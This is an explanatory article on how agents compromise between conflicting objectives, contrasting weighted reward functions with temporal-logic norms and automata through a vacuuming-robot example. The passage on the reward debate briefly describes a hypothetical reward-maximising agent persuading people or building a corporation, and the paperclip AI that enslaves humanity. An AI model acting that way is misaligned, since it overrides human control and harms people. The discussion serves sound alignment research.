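# Reward balancing and temporal logic as ways to compromise between objectives

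## Two ways to write down several objectives

Artificial agents often have objectives that they cannot all meet, so their designers need a rule for compromise. Two research traditions offer such rules. One gives each objective a reward function, which assigns a number to every step the agent takes, and balances the numbers. The other writes each objective as a formula of temporal logic, a formal language about what happens over time, and then decides which formulas the agent should satisfy, how often, or how fully. *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) claims that temporal logic has advantages in what it can represent and how well people can interpret it.

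A robot's objectives can conflict in ways that better planning cannot remove, so it needs a way to compromise between them. An earlier paper, *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017), describes a robot that vacuums two rooms it shares with a person. The robot should keep the rooms clean, avoid damage to itself, and not talk to the person while the person is talking. The person keeps making new messes, so the robot cannot keep the rooms clean all the time. Its battery is small, so it has to leave dirt on the floor while it recharges or soon be unable to vacuum at all. Vacuuming a puddle would damage the robot, but the floor stays dirty while it waits for the puddle to dry. If there is broken glass on the floor while the person is on the phone, the robot can interrupt the call with a warning, damage itself by vacuuming up the glass, or do neither and risk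 an injury.

### The robot's world and its rewards

Both traditions usually model the world as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. In the robot example, a state might include where the robot and the person are, how much charge is left and which floors are dirty. The actions include vacuuming, docking and moving. If the person makes a mess with probability 0.2 at each step, a clean room with the person in it has a 0.2 probability of being dirty one step later.

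A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, which may be infinite. For example, the floor is dirty and the robot vacuums, then the floor is clean and the robot moves east. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, in each situation. "Vacuum if this floor is dirty, otherwise go to the dock" is a *stationary* policy, meaning that it depends only on the current state. "Vacuum the room you did not vacuum last time" also depends on history, unless the state records which room the robot vacuumed last.

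A reward function gives a number to each step, and the agent maximises the expected sum of those numbers over the trajectory. Usually the sum is discounted, which means the reward at step t is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The total is then r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, which stays finite even if the run never ends. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for each step when the rooms are clean, and γ is 0.9. If the rooms are always clean, the total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the first three steps are dirty and the rest clean, the total falls by 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 to 7.29. The same three dirty steps much later would barely reduce the total.

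The Markov assumption, as Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) describe it in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, is that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action, and that the reward depends only on the most recent transition. Under this assumption, the best action depends only on the current state, which makes these problems practical to solve. Kasenberg (2017) points out in *AI Ethics* that whether a tenant has to pay rent today depends on whether the tenant has already paid this month. If the state leaves this out, the assumption fails, because the state doesn't hold enough information to reward payment correctly. Adding "paid this month" to the state fixes the problem, but someone has to know to add it.

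### Rules as formulas

The logical tradition begins with atomic propositions, basic statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the rooms are clean" or "the robot is docked". A labelling function lists which of them hold in each state, and so turns a trajectory into a sequence of lists. Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds formulas out of these propositions using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→) and four operators about time:

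- X φ ("next") holds if φ holds at the next step.
- G φ ("always") holds if φ holds now and at every later step.
- F φ ("eventually") holds if φ holds now or at some later step.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.

The operators combine freely. G (batteryLow → X docked) means that whenever the battery is low, the robot is on its dock one step later. If F replaces X, the robot must still reach its dock, but it can take any number of steps.

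The logic came from the study of computer programs. Pnueli (1977) introduced it for reasoning about how programs behave as they run, with a single temporal operator meaning "forever", and other researchers added "next" and "until" afterwards, according to *The Temporal Logic of Actions* (1991). Kasenberg and Scheutz borrowed it for norms, their word for the moral, social and practical rules an agent should follow. Their robot has four. In a house with one person they come to this:

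| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Keep all the rooms clean | G roomsClean |
| Do not get damaged | G ¬robotDamaged |
| Do not injure the person or allow an injury | G ¬personInjured |
| Do not talk to the person while the person is talking | G (¬robotTalks U ¬personTalks) |

The first three are easy to read. The fourth is less straightforward because "until" holds only if its second part eventually comes true. A robot that stays silent beside a person who never stops talking therefore violates the fourth formula, even though it isn't being rude. A variant called "weak until" does not require the second part to happen, so it fits the English rule better.

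A reasonable-looking formula can also fail to enforce the intended order. In *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019) give the example of telling a robot to visit the kitchen and then the office. An expert might write F (kitchen ∧ F office), which means that the robot is in the kitchen at some point and is in the office then or later. But a robot that goes to the office first, then the kitchen, then the office again also satisfies this formula. Ruling that out requires adding (¬office) U kitchen, which keeps the robot out of the office until it has been in the kitchen. Menghi and colleagues collected 245 mission requirements from the robotics literature and derived 22 reusable patterns from them, largely to help engineers avoid this kind of mistake. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön,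 Banse and colleagues (2026) also assume that most users lack the expertise to write such formulas, and use a small model to translate spoken-style instructions into them.

The main difference between a reward function and an LTL formula is that a reward function scores every step, and the total can take any value, while a formula is either true or false of the whole trajectory. The three dirty steps from before lower the discounted reward from 10 to 7.29, and a fourth would lower it a little more. G roomsClean is false whether the rooms are dirty for one step or for ever. An agent with a formula as its objective therefore maximises the satisfaction probability, the chance that its trajectory makes the formula true.

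The two kinds of score can rank the same policies in opposite orders. In an example from *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), an agent can take a gamble that reaches the goal at once with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves it stuck for good. Or it can go to a waiting state, from which it moves on to the goal with some small probability at every step. Suppose that probability is 0.01, γ is 0.9, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends at the goal. The gamble then has an expected value of 4.5 and the slow route about 0.74, so a reward-maximising agent gambles. Under the formula F goal, the gamble has a satisfaction probability of 0.5 and the slow route has 1, because the agent is certain to reach the goal eventually. Discounting causes the disagreement here, and once γ rises above about 0.99, the slow route has the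 higher expected reward too.

### What a compromise has to settle

With several reward functions, each policy has a list of scores, one expected discounted sum per objective. Suppose one policy keeps the robot's rooms clean on 90% of steps and interrupts the person six times a day, a second keeps them clean on 80% of steps with one interruption a day, and a third on 75% with three. Nobody who cares only about these two things should want the third policy, since the second is better on both. The choice between the first two depends on how much cleanliness matters relative to avoiding interruptions. A policy is Pareto optimal when no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. If these three are the only policies available, the first two are Pareto optimal and the third is not.

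A single reward function ranks any two policies. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) explains that several reward functions give only a partial ordering, which leaves many pairs unranked until somebody supplies further information about priorities, most often by combining the rewards into a weighted sum. The guide also gives a reason to keep the rewards separate. Suppose a robot smashes a vase and its owner asks why it did not swerve. With a single score, the robot can report only that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451, whereas with separate scores it can report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of running into the family dog by 0.5%. The owner can then dispute either the estimate or the priority.

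Formulas need a tie-breaker even more. If we join all the robot's norms with "and" and look for the policy most likely to satisfy the combined formula, every policy in the robot's house has probability zero, because the person is certain to make another mess at some point. Every policy is therefore optimal, including one that leaves the robot on its dock for ever while the dirt piles up. Kasenberg and Scheutz call this situation, in which the agent has no chance of obeying all its norms, a norm conflict.

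A rule for compromise therefore has to determine which objective to relax, by how much, and for how long. At the puddle, most people would relax the cleaning rule until the water dries and expect the robot to keep cleaning the other room in the meantime. A robot that gave up on both rooms would relax the rule more than necessary, and one that never returned to the first room would relax it for longer than necessary. Pareto optimality excludes these plainly wasteful choices, but it doesn't determine how to weigh dirt against an interruption.

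### Where the comparison comes from

The comparison began as an argument about value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want them to. Stuart Russell and others had proposed doing this with inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds behaviour that earns a lot of reward. The inverse method starts with observed behaviour, infers a reward function that would explain it, and trains the agent to maximise it. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, argued that this could not by itself make a machine act ethically. A year later, Kasenberg and Scheutz condensed the argument to three objections: Markovian reward functions cannot capture norms that are complex in time, reward functions are hard to interpret, and they can be hard to carry over to new environments.

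To support the objection about time, Arnold and colleagues built a tiny MDP that amounts to three rooms in a row, with two rules. After being in the left room, the agent must go to the middle room and then on to the right. After being in the right room, it must go to the middle room and then not back to the right. To obey both rules, the agent has to shuttle from end to end, so it must alternate between two actions in the middle room. But for any Markovian reward function on these three states, at least one optimal policy is stationary and always takes the same action in the middle room. An agent that always turns right there bounces between the middle and right rooms and breaks the second rule on every round. If it chooses by coin toss instead, it breaks one of the rules half the time. So no Markovian reward function on these states can make obeying both rules the only optimal behaviour.

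Arnold and colleagues raise two problems with adding the missing memory to the state. An agent ready for every conceivable norm would have to store its entire history, so it would never be in the same state twice and could not generalise from what it had seen. If it stored only what mattered, it would need some way to find out what that was, and inverse reinforcement learning does not provide one. Similarly, in Kasenberg's rent example, a robot watching tenants pay does not know in advance that it needs to remember whether they have already paid this month.

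The case for interpretability rested on accountability. People judge conduct by asking what someone intended, what their reasons were, which norm applied, and what they would have done if things had been different. Arnold and colleagues argued that a system that has only absorbed a pattern of behaviour can't answer these questions, and that its overseers have no explicit rule to inspect or correct when it makes a mistake. Kasenberg more bluntly called a learned reward function "a relationship between some numbers and some other numbers".

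On generalisation, Arnold and colleagues noted that a learner does not control which situations it observes. It may never see what to do in some situations, and nobody would want a demonstration of the worst ones. Kasenberg added that a reward function is defined over the states of one environment, and that it is unclear how to translate it to an environment with different states, even when the moral principle is the same.

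The 2017 paper also objected that a machine can learn from bad examples. Suppose a shopper can buy a 30-dollar trinket that is worth 60 dollars to them, or steal it and risk a penalty of 100. Ignoring the small cost of time spent in the shop, stealing has the higher expected value whenever the chance of being caught is below 30%, and a machine that learns from such shoppers will learn to shoplift. Arnold and colleagues conceded that this is a problem for learning morality by observation in general. It would also affect a machine that learned formulas, and it is not among the three objections of 2018.

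In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz contrast their method with earlier work on learning several objectives from behaviour. One method, from 2011, sorted observed trajectories into clusters and inferred a reward function for each. Another, from 2016, learned the weights of several objectives to produce a Pareto optimal policy. They wrote that these methods "balance reward functions", while theirs "leverages the representational power and interpretability of temporal logic". Their method also learns a weight for each norm from observed behaviour, so the disagreement is over whether the weights should multiply rewards or the cost of violating a formula.

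That sentence contains two claims. The first, about representational power, is that temporal logic can express objectives that reward functions cannot, in particular ones that depend on what happened earlier. Jothimurugan and colleagues repeat a version of this claim, using the example of going to a place and then coming back. The right reward for being in a given spot depends on which leg of the trip the agent is on, but a function of only the current state and action cannot depend on the leg. The second claim, about interpretability, is that a person can understand what the agent is trying to do more easily from a set of formulas than from reward functions. This claim is also still current. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) justifies its use of logical languages by calling them "concise and intuitive to humans".

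## How reward functions are balanced

Designers usually balance several reward functions by giving each one a weight and adding them up. This weighted sum is easy to optimise because it reduces the problem to an ordinary MDP with one reward. However, some reasonable compromises are not optimal under any weights, and the rules that can find them are harder to optimise or require more from the designer.

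### From weights to a policy

With n objectives, each step earns a list of n rewards, known as a vector reward. If rₜ is the list for step t, the value of a policy π is also a list:

V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E is the expected value, the average over all the ways a run could go. The weighted sum turns this list into a single score:

w · V(π) = w₁V₁(π) + w₂V₂(π) + … + wₙVₙ(π)

The weights are positive and add up to 1. Each weight is how much one unit of its objective adds to the score, as Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*. In their example of a mine, each objective is the expected kilos of one mineral, its weight is the price per kilo, and the score is the money earned. If prices change every day, the mine's operator can compute in advance a set of policies that includes a best one for every possible list of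 prices, then look up the right one each morning.

When the weights are known, they lead to a policy in three steps:

1. The designer replaces the list of rewards at each step with one number, w · rₜ. This doesn't change how policies rank, because weighting the totals gives the same result as adding up the weighted steps.
2. An algorithm computes the value v(s) of each state s, which is the best weighted total the agent can expect from there. It uses the Bellman equation, v(s) = maxₐ [w · r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)], which adds the reward for an action to the discounted value of the states that may follow.
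3. In each state, the agent takes the action that achieves the maximum.

Suppose the vacuuming robot has one patch of dirt to clean while the person is on the phone, and the call will be over by the next step. Removing the dirt earns 1 for cleanliness, and vacuuming during the call earns −1 for quiet. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, the weight on cleanliness w, and the weight on quiet 1 − w. Vacuuming after the call earns w, so waiting one step is worth 0.9w. Vacuuming at once is worth w − (1 − w), or 2w − 1. This is more than 0.9w, and the robot vacuums during the call, only if w is above 10/11, or about 0.91.

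In this example, raising the weight on cleanliness from 0.5 to 0.9 has no effect, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.92 changes what the robot does. Hayes and colleagues warn that outcomes need not change in proportion to weights. An engineer who wants to double a plant's power output therefore can't simply double the weight on power. In practice, engineers try some weights, watch the behaviour and adjust until it looks acceptable. This tests only a few of the possible weightings, so an acceptable policy may be far from the best one. For example, one study used a single reward to train a controller for a wet clutch, which should engage quickly and smoothly, and got acceptable results. A later study compared several ways of combining the two aims and found better policies.

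### Weights depend on units

Suppose one policy is worth (10, 0), meaning 10 for cleanliness and 0 for quiet, and another is worth (0, 9). With a weight of 0.5 on each objective, the policies score 5 and 4.5, so the first wins. If the designer now measures quiet in units ten times smaller, the second policy is worth (0, 90) and wins by 45 to 5, even though the robot and the house haven't changed. The designer can restore the original choice by making the weight on quiet ten times smaller relative to the weight on cleanliness. A statement like "quiet and cleanliness matter equally" therefore doesn't determine any behaviour until someone says how much quiet counts as one unit.

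A common remedy is to put all the rewards on the same scale. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) does this for search agents, which look things up before they answer a question. One reward measures how well the answer matches the correct one, and the other measures progress in finding the right material. Both range from 0 to 1, and the total is the first plus 0.25 times the second. A fully correct answer therefore always beats one that scores 0, however good the search was. But an answer scoring 0.4 after a perfect search totals 0.65, which beats an answer scoring 0.6 after a search that scored 0. To choose the weight, the researchers tried several values on 3,840 saved runs and counted how often the search reward reversed the ranking of two answers.

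Rescaling still requires the designer to judge relative importance. Each interruption lowers the reward by 0.1 on the new scale if the designer takes ten interruptions a day as the worst case, but by only 0.01 if the worst case is a hundred. Choosing the worst case has the same effect as choosing a weight, and is easier to overlook.

### A compromise that no weights pick

Even if everyone agrees on the units, weighted sums have a more basic problem: there may be no weights that select a balanced policy. Suppose the robot can follow one of three deterministic policies for a whole run: an all-clean policy worth (10, 0), an all-quiet policy worth (0, 10), and a balanced policy worth (4, 4). All three are Pareto optimal. With weight w on cleanliness and 1 − w on quiet, their scores are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. At least one of the first two scores is always 5 or more, so the balanced policy never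 scores highest.

If the balanced policy were worth (6, 6), it would have the highest weighted sum for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. This is because (6, 6) lies beyond the straight line between (10, 0) and (0, 10), on which the two values add up to 10, while (4, 4) falls short of it. Maximizing a weighted sum finds only policies on the convex hull, the outer edge of the possible values. It misses any Pareto optimal policy that lies in a dent, or concave region, between two others. *gTLO* (2022) calls linear methods incomplete for this reason.

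People can have good reasons to want a policy in the dent. In another version of the mining example, Roijers and colleagues imagine an owner who can send the equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with a different mineral, or a poorer site with both. The owner prefers the poorer site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, and no list of prices represents that preference.

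### Average results and individual runs

The robot could also toss a coin at the start of each run and follow the all-clean policy on heads and the all-quiet policy on tails. On average this is worth (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both objectives. But no single run is worth (5, 5), because the person gets either no quiet or no cleaning.

Whether the coin toss is an improvement depends on when we apply the person's preferences. Let u be a utility function, which turns a list of totals into one number for how much the person likes it. There are two ways to use it:

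- Utility of the average: u(E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …])
- Average utility: E[u(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)]

Suppose the person cares only about the worse-performing objective, so u is the smaller of the two totals, and every run of the balanced policy is worth (4, 4). The utility of the coin toss's average totals is then 5, but its average utility is 0, because the smaller total is 0 in every run. The balanced policy scores 4 on both measures, so it is worse than the coin toss on utility of the average and better on average utility. For a weighted sum, the two measures are always equal, so it doesn't matter which one is used.

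Hayes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early days can make up for late ones, so the right measure is the utility of the average outcome. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to go well on its own, so the right measure is the average utility across journeys. Average utility also suits a patient who will go through a treatment only once.

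Weighted sums are sometimes said to reach the whole Pareto front, the set of all Pareto optimal policies. This is true if the agent can choose between policies by tossing a coin. An agent can achieve any average on the line between two policies by biasing the coin suitably, which fills in the dents. Every Pareto optimal average then lies on the outer edge, where it has the highest weighted sum for some weights. Roijers and colleagues conclude that it is enough to find the deterministic policies that are best for some weights, and then to mix neighbouring ones. Mixing policies that are not neighbours can give worse results. For example, if a policy worth (7, 7) were available, a fair coin toss between all-clean and all-quiet would do worse on both objectives.

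Weights alone don't make an algorithm return the mixture that someone wants. With equal weights, all-clean, all-quiet and every mixture of the two score 5, so an algorithm that maximises the weighted sum could return any of them and would usually return a deterministic one.

*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) deals with one such case, where the aim is to make the worst-off objective as good as possible. Each list of weights has a best achievable weighted sum. This best score is a convex function of the weights, so standard optimisation methods can find its minimum. In the robot's case, the best score is the larger of 10w and 10(1 − w). At w = 0.5 it reaches its minimum of 5, which is also the value of the worse-off objective under the coin toss. The designer no longer has to supply weights but still has to choose units, because the method compares one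 unit of cleanliness directly with one unit of quiet.

Some applications rule out random policies. Patients would probably object if their doctor chose between medicines at random, and nobody should run a dam with a policy that might randomly flood the town below. Without randomness, the dents in the Pareto front return, and weighted sums miss the policies in them.

An agent can sometimes do better than a compromise action, without randomness, by alternating between actions that each serve one objective. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example from 1982 with one state and three actions, worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) each time the agent takes them. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, always taking the (1, 1) action is worth (10, 10). Alternating between the other two is worth about (15.8, 14.2), and it gives that result in every run. The agent has to remember which action it took last, so this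 policy is not stationary. A robot that can clean in the morning and keep quiet in the afternoon should therefore do that rather than choose between them at random. Always taking the balanced action is useful when switching is impossible or expensive, as it might be for a company choosing the site of a mine.

### Other rules for combining rewards

Several other rules can pick policies that a weighted sum misses. Applied to the robot's three policies, they give these results:

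| Rule | Best of the three policies | Best if coin tosses count by their average |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with equal weights | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | Either of these or any mixture |
| Smallest shortfall from a target of (10, 10) | (4, 4) | (5, 5) |
| Most cleanliness with at least 3 for quiet | (4, 4) | (7, 3) |
| Cleanliness first, quiet only to break ties | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |

**Nonlinear scalarisation** replaces the weighted sum with some other function of the totals. The second row of the table uses the Chebyshev function, which compares each total Vᵢ with a target pᵢ:

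f(V) = −maxᵢ wᵢ|pᵢ − Vᵢ| − ε Σᵢ wᵢ|pᵢ − Vᵢ|

The first term penalises the largest weighted shortfall. The second, in which ε is a very small number, ensures that any improvement raises the score. With equal weights and ε = 0.01, all-clean and all-quiet each score −5.05, and the balanced policy scores −3.06. Every Pareto optimal policy is best under this function for some weights, including policies in a dent. The designer has to supply the target as well as the weights.

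The function no longer adds up over steps, so the Bellman equation, which relies on adding up rewards step by step, doesn't apply here. Suppose the target is (3, 3), and an agent earns (0, 3) on one step and (3, 0) on the next, without discounting. Its total is exactly on target, so it scores 0. But if we score each step separately, each gets −1.515, and the sum is −3.03.

The best action can also depend on what the agent has already earned. Suppose only the smaller of two reward totals counts, and the agent can choose between (4, 4) and (0, 5). If it has already earned (3, 3), it should take (4, 4) and finish with (7, 7). If it has earned (5, 0), it should take (0, 5) and finish with (5, 5), because (4, 4) would leave it with (9, 4). The state therefore has to include the totals so far, which can make it much larger. The memory problem that Arnold and colleagues raised about norms also arises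 here, although each reward on its own is Markovian.

Two recent methods try to make nonlinear rules practical. One of them, *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), combines a weighted Chebyshev function with an actor-critic algorithm, in which one part learns how to act and another learns to estimate how good those actions are. The paper proves that, with suitable learning rates, the number of samples needed to get within an error of ε of a solution grows roughly as 1/ε² and also depends on the smallest weight. The guarantee covers "Pareto-stationary" solutions, which no small change can improve on every objective at once, though a larger change might.

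The other method looks more like logic. In *Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*, El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso rescale each objective's expected total so that 0 means complete failure and 1 means complete fulfilment. They then combine the objectives with a power mean, ((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p), where the designer chooses p. The power mean is the ordinary average at p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p falls towards 0, and approaches the minimum as p falls further. On this scale, the robot's policies score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). The ordinary average ranks either extreme policy above the balanced one, 0.5 to 0.4, while the geometric mean ranks the balanced policy higher, 0.4 to 0.

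A designer can also add a bonus to one objective's score, so that the agent concentrates on the other objective until its score catches up. El Mabsout and colleagues report that their algorithm learned from experience up to 500% more efficiently than Soft Actor-Critic, a standard method that uses a single reward. But the designer has to decide what counts as half-fulfilled for every objective, and the researchers warn that a badly chosen scale distorts the priorities.

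**Thresholds and constraints** ask for a minimum on some objectives and the maximum on another. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* takes the view that this is often the easiest way to state a problem. ​In this 2020 post, a constrained MDP has several reward functions, one to maximise and the others to limit which policies the agent may use. With one limit c, the problem is:

maximise V₁(π) subject to V₂(π) ≥ c

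A standard way to solve it uses a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ that acts as a price on falling short:

minimise over λ ≥ 0 the maximum over π of V₁(π) + λ(V₂(π) − c)

For any fixed λ, the combined objective is a weighted sum, with weight 1 on the main objective and λ on the limited one. The algorithm raises λ when the policy violates the limit and lowers it when there is room to spare. So the designer supplies a limit in meaningful units, such as "at most two interruptions a day", and the algorithm finds the weight.

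The multiplier method also relies on weighted sums, so it can miss the same policies. Suppose the robot needs at least 3 for quiet. The all-clean policy scores highest when λ is below 1 but fails this requirement, while the all-quiet policy scores highest when λ is above 1 and does no cleaning. At λ = 1, both score 7 and the balanced policy scores only 5. Following all-clean in 70% of runs and all-quiet in the rest then gives an average of 7 for cleaning and 3 for quiet, which meets the requirement exactly. If the designer has ruled out choosing between policies at random, the balanced policy is the right choice, but no value of λ selects it.

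The limit in this formula also applies to the average. Under the 70% mixture, most runs have no quiet at all. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley's *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* considers applying a threshold to each run instead. The total may pass the threshold and later drop below it, so nobody can score the run until it ends. The agent then gets zero reward until the last step, which slows learning. The state also has to include the totals so far.

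Limits also fail if the designer picks them badly. If a limit is too strict, no policy meets it, and the constraint alone gives no way to choose between a policy that barely misses it and one that misses it badly. If it is too loose, the agent has no reason to do better than the minimum. Trying a range of limits can help when the designer doesn't know what is achievable. *Divide and Conquer* (2024) explores the Pareto front piece by piece this way. It solves a constrained problem for a target region, with a reward chosen so that any solution is Pareto optimal.

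**Lexicographic priority** needs only a ranking of the objectives, with no weights or targets. Among the policies with the highest V₁, the agent chooses the one with the highest V₂. This suits cases where no amount of a lower-ranked objective can make up for a loss on a higher-ranked one. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) points out that no single number can represent such an ordering. This is true when the ordering must cover every possible pair of totals. With finitely many policies, a large enough weight on the first objective gives the same ranking, but the designer has to know how large. To rank (10, 0) above (9.99, 1000), the weight on the first objective must be more than 100,000 times the weight on the second.

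The same example shows the main weakness of a strict ranking. A difference of 0.01 on the top objective outweighs a difference of 1,000 on the next, even if the 0.01 is only an error in the agent's estimates. Exact ties are rare when an agent learns its values from experience, so lower objectives may rarely count. Designers can treat all values above a threshold as tied, but then they have to choose a threshold again. If the robot needs only 3 for cleanliness before quiet counts, it picks the balanced policy.

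### Is a single reward enough?

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) began a dispute about how much a single reward can achieve when they proposed, in *Reward is enough*, that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. For example, a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would have to learn to recognise and handle utensils, and perhaps to persuade children to make less mess. Their main example is AlphaZero, which learned to play Go from a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It discovered new openings and learned to balance attack and defence without separate objectives for these skills.

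Silver and colleagues define reward as a single number, or scalar, at each step. They state that it "can represent weighted combinations of objectives" and treat learning with several objectives as a special case, whose solutions may not carry over to the general problem. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the single reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with one entry. They also point out that no weights can select the policies in concave regions.

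That objection is right about weighted sums, but it doesn't rule out a single reward. If the robot gets one reward at the end of each run, equal to the smaller of its two totals, the balanced policy earns 4 and the other two earn 0. Vamplew and colleagues accept in their post that a nonlinear reward like this is possible, and object mainly that it slows learning and enlarges the state. Their stronger point is that a reward that scores each run separately can't capture the utility of the average, because it can't measure how well runs balance out over time. It therefore doesn't fit the commuter with the flexible employer.

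An agent with several rewards still needs a utility function to choose between policies, and according to the post this step happens inside the agent, so the argument about which case is more general matters less than it seems to. Keeping the rewards separate still has practical advantages. If people's priorities change, an agent that has learned about each objective can switch to a new policy almost at once, while an agent with a single reward has to learn again. Separate rewards also let an agent explain its trade-offs, as in the example of the smashed vase. The post acknowledges that these methods usually need more computation and that researchers have spent far less effort on refining them.

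Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Animals have many drives, and how they trade one for another depends on the situation. For example, food is worth more to a hungry animal. This is weaker evidence against a single reward, because a single reward can depend on the state, which can include the animal's hunger.

The safety argument is more serious. To show how much a simple reward could achieve, Silver and colleagues describe an agent that is rewarded for each round pebble it collects and might learn to use tools, persuade people to help, or build a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up every available resource. They would add objectives for safety and ethics, and have people regularly review the agent's trade-offs. Even if many different rewards could produce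 intelligence, as Silver and colleagues argued, that doesn't tell us which reward would make an intelligent agent behave well.

Extra objectives help only if designers think of the right ones. One reader of the post asked what the approach offers beyond the obvious consequences of splitting a reward into several channels. The reply was that a single reward covering everything is very hard to specify, and that one channel could be the output of a set of ethical rules. *Reward is not enough* (2022) rejects the framework more broadly, arguing that reward maximisation doesn't explain the behaviour we observe, and splitting the reward would not answer that criticism.

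Silver and colleagues distinguish their proposal from the older "reward hypothesis", which holds that maximising a single reward can represent any goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives the conditions under which this claim is true. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward can represent a goal only if any two outcomes can be compared and any two values have a common measure. Someone who can't say how much quiet is worth an hour of cleaning has not yet met that condition, and so has no single reward to give the robot.

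## How a temporal logic statement becomes a policy

A temporal logic formula is true or false of a whole trajectory, but an agent has to choose an action at every step. The formula is therefore usually turned into an automaton that tracks how much of the task is done, and the automaton's state is added to the state of the MDP. An agent that knows the MDP's transition probabilities can then compute the policy most likely to satisfy the formula. If the agent has to learn those probabilities, it is not guaranteed to find that policy for most formulas.

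Suppose a delivery robot has to fetch a parcel, then reach a desk, and never cross the wet floor:

G ¬wet ∧ F (parcel ∧ F desk)

Here "parcel" is true when the robot picks up the parcel, "desk" when it is at the desk, and "wet" when it is on the wet floor.

### From formula to automaton

An automaton for this formula needs four memory states. It starts in Searching and updates once per step, depending on which propositions are true.

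| Memory state | What has happened so far | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | The robot has not picked up the parcel | Picking it up leads to Fetched |
| Fetched | The robot has picked up the parcel | Reaching the desk leads to Delivered |
| Delivered | The robot has picked up the parcel and then reached the desk | Only the wet floor |
| Failed | The robot has been on the wet floor | Nothing |

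Touching the wet floor leads to Failed from every other memory state. Passing the desk while Searching doesn't change the memory state, so the robot has to reach the desk after picking up the parcel. The formula doesn't require the robot to still have the parcel when it reaches the desk, so a robot that drops it on the way also ends up in Delivered.

Reaching Delivered is not enough to satisfy the formula, because G ¬wet requires the robot to stay dry forever. A robot that delivers the parcel and drives into a puddle a year later violates the formula, so the test has to cover the infinite future. Under *Büchi acceptance*, some of the automaton's transitions count as accepting, and a trajectory satisfies the formula if it produces accepting transitions infinitely often. In this example, the accepting transitions are those that end in Delivered. A robot that delivers the parcel and stays dry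 produces one at every step after delivery, while a robot that gets wet produces only finitely many.

Some formulas need a different acceptance condition. F G docked, for example, means that from some point on the robot stays docked for ever. A deterministic automaton (one with a single possible next state at each step) can't express this formula with Büchi acceptance, because the robot may still leave however long it has been docked. With *Rabin acceptance* it can, because we can also list states that the automaton may visit only finitely often. A Rabin automaton has one or more pairs of lists, and a trajectory passes if, for at least one pair, it visits the states on the first list only finitely often and some state on the second infinitely often. For F G docked, "undocked" goes on the first list and "docked" on the second.

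Another option is to keep Büchi acceptance and let the automaton guess when the robot has docked for the last time. If the robot leaves after that, the run fails. *Multi-objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) uses automata of this kind, and the agent makes the guess as an extra action. "ω-regular" objectives are those that a Büchi automaton can recognise, and they include every LTL formula. The automaton has to be "good for MDPs", which means that an agent can reach the best satisfaction probability by making its guesses without seeing the future. Every LTL formula has such an automaton.

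In the worst case, the automaton's size grows double-exponentially with the size of the formula (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026, *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*). Tasks with a definite end allow a simpler test, in which a trajectory passes if the automaton is in an accepting state at the last step. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) use this finite version in *Do It for HER*. They also note that somebody has to write the code that decides when a proposition such as "parcel" is true. For a warehouse robot, this may depend on the robot's distance from the object and the object's ID and weight. Their extended logic lets the designer put such conditions directly into the formula.

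### The best route to the desk

Each state of the product MDP pairs a place with a memory state, such as (shelf, Searching) or (desk, Fetched). When the robot acts, its place changes with the same probabilities as in the original MDP, and the memory state then changes according to what is true in the new place. With ten places and four memory states, the product has at most 40 states. A policy that depends only on the current product state can send the robot away from the desk before it has the parcel and keep it at the desk afterwards. In the original MDP, that policy would need memory.

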